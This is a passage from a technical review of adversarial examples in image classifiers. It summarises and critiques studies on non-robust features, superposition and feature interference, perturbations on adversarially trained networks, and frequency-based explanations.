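The relabelling experiment shows that the features help a network trained with class labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether these features help with anything else. A pattern, such as the same small mark stamped on every training picture of a cat, can predict labels without carrying much information about the image.

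The experiment used two versions of each dataset, one with images matched to the internal responses of an adversarially trained network and the other with images matched to those of an ordinary network. New networks were then trained on each version in four ways. One method used labels, and the other three had the network match different crops and recolourings of the same picture, fill in hidden patches, or remove added noise, all without labels. A linear classifier on top of each network measured how much the network had learned about the classes. The score was the classifier's accuracy as a fraction of the accuracy reached with the original images.

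On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four scores was 0.79 for the robust features and 0.31 for the non-robust ones. The non-robust features did well only when the network learned from labels. Perturbations computed on a network trained one way rarely fooled networks trained another way. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a particular way of learning.

This narrows the 2019 claim without refuting it. Ilyas and colleagues defined usefulness as correlation with the label, and the features still correlate with it. The test also used only features that a label-trained network relies on, and networks trained without labels may have different fragile features. The way the images were made may matter too. The examples that Li and colleagues print began as random noise. In the 2019 study, starting from noise instead of photographs cut the accuracy obtained from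 non-robust features from 87.7% to 45.6%.

Networks trained on the robust features without labels had hardly any robustness, and even the network trained with labels had little under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget. This undermines the idea that the data alone determine whether a network is robust.

### Superposition

A more recent proposal tries to explain what the accounts above do not, which is how a faint pattern gains so much influence inside a network. It starts from how networks store information. Many researchers think that a layer represents each concept, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in the space of its activations. (They also call these concepts features, meaning something inside the network rather than in the image.) A layer with d units has room for only d perpendicular directions, but a network can store more features than that by letting their directions overlap, which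 is called superposition.

If feature i has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, of length one, the layer's activation is $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. Reading off feature j gives

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

The classifier's reading for one feature includes interference, which is the sum of small contributions from other features that overlap with it. Interference stays small on ordinary images because only a few features are active at once. Suppose 50 features each overlap with "dog" by 0.1. An attacker who raises each of them by 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the reading for "dog" without adding anything dog-like to the picture. The perturbation would look like noise because it combines fragments of 50 unrelated patterns.

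Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in a toy model trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. The model stores more features when each one is rarer in the training data. They trained 30 models, varying how rare the features were, and attacked each with a single gradient step 10% as long as the average input. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped when the features were arranged in opposite pairs.

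Adversarial training, in turn, reduced superposition. In the pair of models that Gorton and Lewis compared in detail, the ordinary one had about twice as much average interference as the robust one. Some robust models resisted attack better than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the directions probably matters as well as their number.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) studied classification instead. In its toy task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network must pass this evidence through a bottleneck with fewer dimensions than there are classes. Because the rule for the correct answer is known, the researchers could check that a perturbation had changed the network's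 answer without changing the correct one.

They derived the L2 perturbation that best raises class k over class j:

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j),$$

where $W_e$ holds the weights leading into the bottleneck and $w_k$ and $w_j$ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. PGD perturbations matched this prediction closely, with cosine similarities of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, compared with about zero for random directions. That agreement is less impressive than it looks. In a linear network, the formula is just the gradient of the difference between two logits, and PGD follows gradients.

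When the toy network's bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network kept the classes perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any perturbation size tried. Whether attacks transferred between separately trained networks depended on whether the networks arranged their classes in the same way, which depended on the data. When the inputs were independent, the arrangements varied and 5% of attacks transferred. The rate was 33% when each class tended to appear with one partner, and 98% when the inputs followed a pattern that fixed the order of all the classes. This gives a mechanism for the suggestion that perturbations transfer because networks learn from similar data.

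### How far superposition reaches in real classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues also inserted bottlenecks just before the final layer of vision transformers. For each successful attack, they correlated the changes in the class logits with the changes predicted from the overlaps between class directions, excluding the original class and the one that replaced it. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the average correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional bottleneck and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

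Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have no such bottleneck, and the two-dimensional version classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one. But strong penalties on large weights can have a similar effect. As the researchers increased the penalty in a transformer without a bottleneck, the number of dimensions it effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

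Overlap between class directions therefore explains little about attacks on a CIFAR-10 network that has plenty of dimensions for its ten classes, yet such networks are easy to fool. Overlap among features in earlier layers might explain those attacks, but these experiments didn't measure it. The mechanism is more likely to operate in ImageNet networks, since a ResNet-18 has to distinguish 1,000 classes using 512 dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

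Gorton and Lewis looked for evidence in ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. Nobody can yet count the features in such a network, so they used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations using a few entries from a large learned dictionary. With the same number of entries, the autoencoders approximated the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, as expected if those networks have less superposition. But those activations could be easier to approximate for other reasons, such as varying in fewer directions.

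In the network's last stage, PGD images activated about 351 dictionary entries, FGSM images about 128, and clean images about 126. The PGD figure fits the idea of many small interfering contributions, but the attack may just have produced activations unlike those the autoencoders were trained on.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026), Elimadi tried to connect superposition with the earlier account. Elimadi used the same toy model but multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6, to stand for robust features, and the other 70 by 0.2, to stand for non-robust ones. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity tested, while ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels. Elimadi proposed that adversarial training discards non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so less overlap.

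The chain is plausible, but the experiment's setup almost guarantees its result. An active weak feature has a value of about 0.2, while the attack's budget is about 1, a tenth of the average input length. The attacker can therefore overwhelm any weak feature, and the model loses very little accuracy by dropping it. The model also reconstructs its inputs rather than predicting classes, so "non-robust" here means only "weak". No one has yet tested whether adversarial training discards the same kind of feature in an image classifier.

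### Perturbations on robust models

Perturbations look different when the attacker computes them on an adversarially trained network. Ilyas and colleagues note that earlier researchers had observed such a network's input gradients look more meaningful to people. These gradients tend to show the edges and shapes of objects rather than static.

Ilyas and colleagues explain this with two classes whose images follow bell-shaped distributions. The best ordinary classifier weights each direction by the difference between the class averages divided by the variance in that direction. In the earlier example, the averages differ in the ratio 1 to 0.1 and the variances are 1 and 0.01, so the weights are in the ratio 1 to 10. The gradient then points mainly along the fainter measurement, at 79 degrees to the line joining the two averages. Robust training acts as if every direction varied more than it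 does. Adding 1 to both variances roughly imitates this and cuts the angle to about 5 degrees. An attacker who follows the new gradient moves the image towards the average of the other class, which a person could recognise.

Tanay and Griffin described the same tilt. In this example, the direction of little variation also helps tell the classes apart, so a classifier that relies on it isn't overfitting.

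McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, used perturbations to compare networks with the human visual system. They worked with brain scans of four people who had looked at 1,000 photographs. They fitted linear formulas that use the internal activations of 14 ordinary networks and several adversarially trained ones to predict activity in brain regions that respond to faces, bodies or places. The scans measure small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons, so the comparison doesn't involve individual cells.

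The ordinary and robust networks predicted the scans about equally well but responded very differently to attack. An L2 change of 5, which people couldn't detect in a pilot test, could push an ordinary network's predicted response to a face far outside the usual range, while shuffled noise of the same size had almost no effect. The researchers then enlarged the perturbations on the robust networks until they changed the predictions as much as the small, invisible ones had on the ordinary networks. The enlarged perturbations aimed at the face region made pictures look either more or less like faces, and those aimed at the place region turned people into parts of the background or blurred the scene.

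Part of that contrast comes from size, since a larger change can more easily form a recognisable shape. A fairer test would give the ordinary networks the larger budget too and check whether their perturbations still look like noise. Size isn't the whole explanation, though, because robust networks' perturbations also affected other networks much more than random noise of equal size did. McNeal and Ratan Murty have not yet shown the altered images to people in a scanner, and the claim that robust networks resemble the brain more closely rests on predictions.

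Their results also limit what we can conclude from transfer. One-step perturbations from one ordinary network hardly affected the predictions built on another, whereas half of Nakkiran's PGD attacks transferred. Nakkiran attacked networks of the same design trained on the same images, while McNeal and Ratan Murty compared many designs and training methods. Networks seem to share fragile features mainly when they have learned in similar ways, as Li and colleagues also found.

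### Whether fine texture accounts for the effect

Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across the picture, such as from bright sky to dark ground, and high frequencies describe changes from one pixel to the next. Because perturbations look like static, many people have assumed that they work by altering high frequencies, which humans barely notice but a network can detect.

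In the 2019 discussion, Hendrycks and Gilmer showed that networks can learn from only the high-frequency part of images. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed this as another example of models learning from data that look meaningless to people.

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues measured the frequencies in PGD perturbations on CIFAR-10. On an ordinary network, the perturbations were more concentrated in high frequencies than natural images are. On an adversarially trained network, their mix of frequencies resembled that of natural images. The high-frequency static therefore comes partly from the network under attack rather than from PGD itself.

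High frequencies are a plausible place to find non-robust features. Natural images vary little at those frequencies, so a classifier needs large weights to use the information there, and these weights amplify small perturbations. But filtering out high frequencies does not make a network robust. Yin and colleagues found that the ordinary network was also sensitive to noise at most lower frequencies, and they concluded that an attacker restricted to low frequencies would still find errors easily. This fits Kurakin and colleagues' finding that JPEG compression undid many attacks but not all.

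Adversarial training reduces a network's sensitivity and also shifts it toward low frequencies. Yin and colleagues found that it made networks more resistant to high-frequency noise but less accurate on images altered by fog or a change of contrast, which mostly affect low frequencies.
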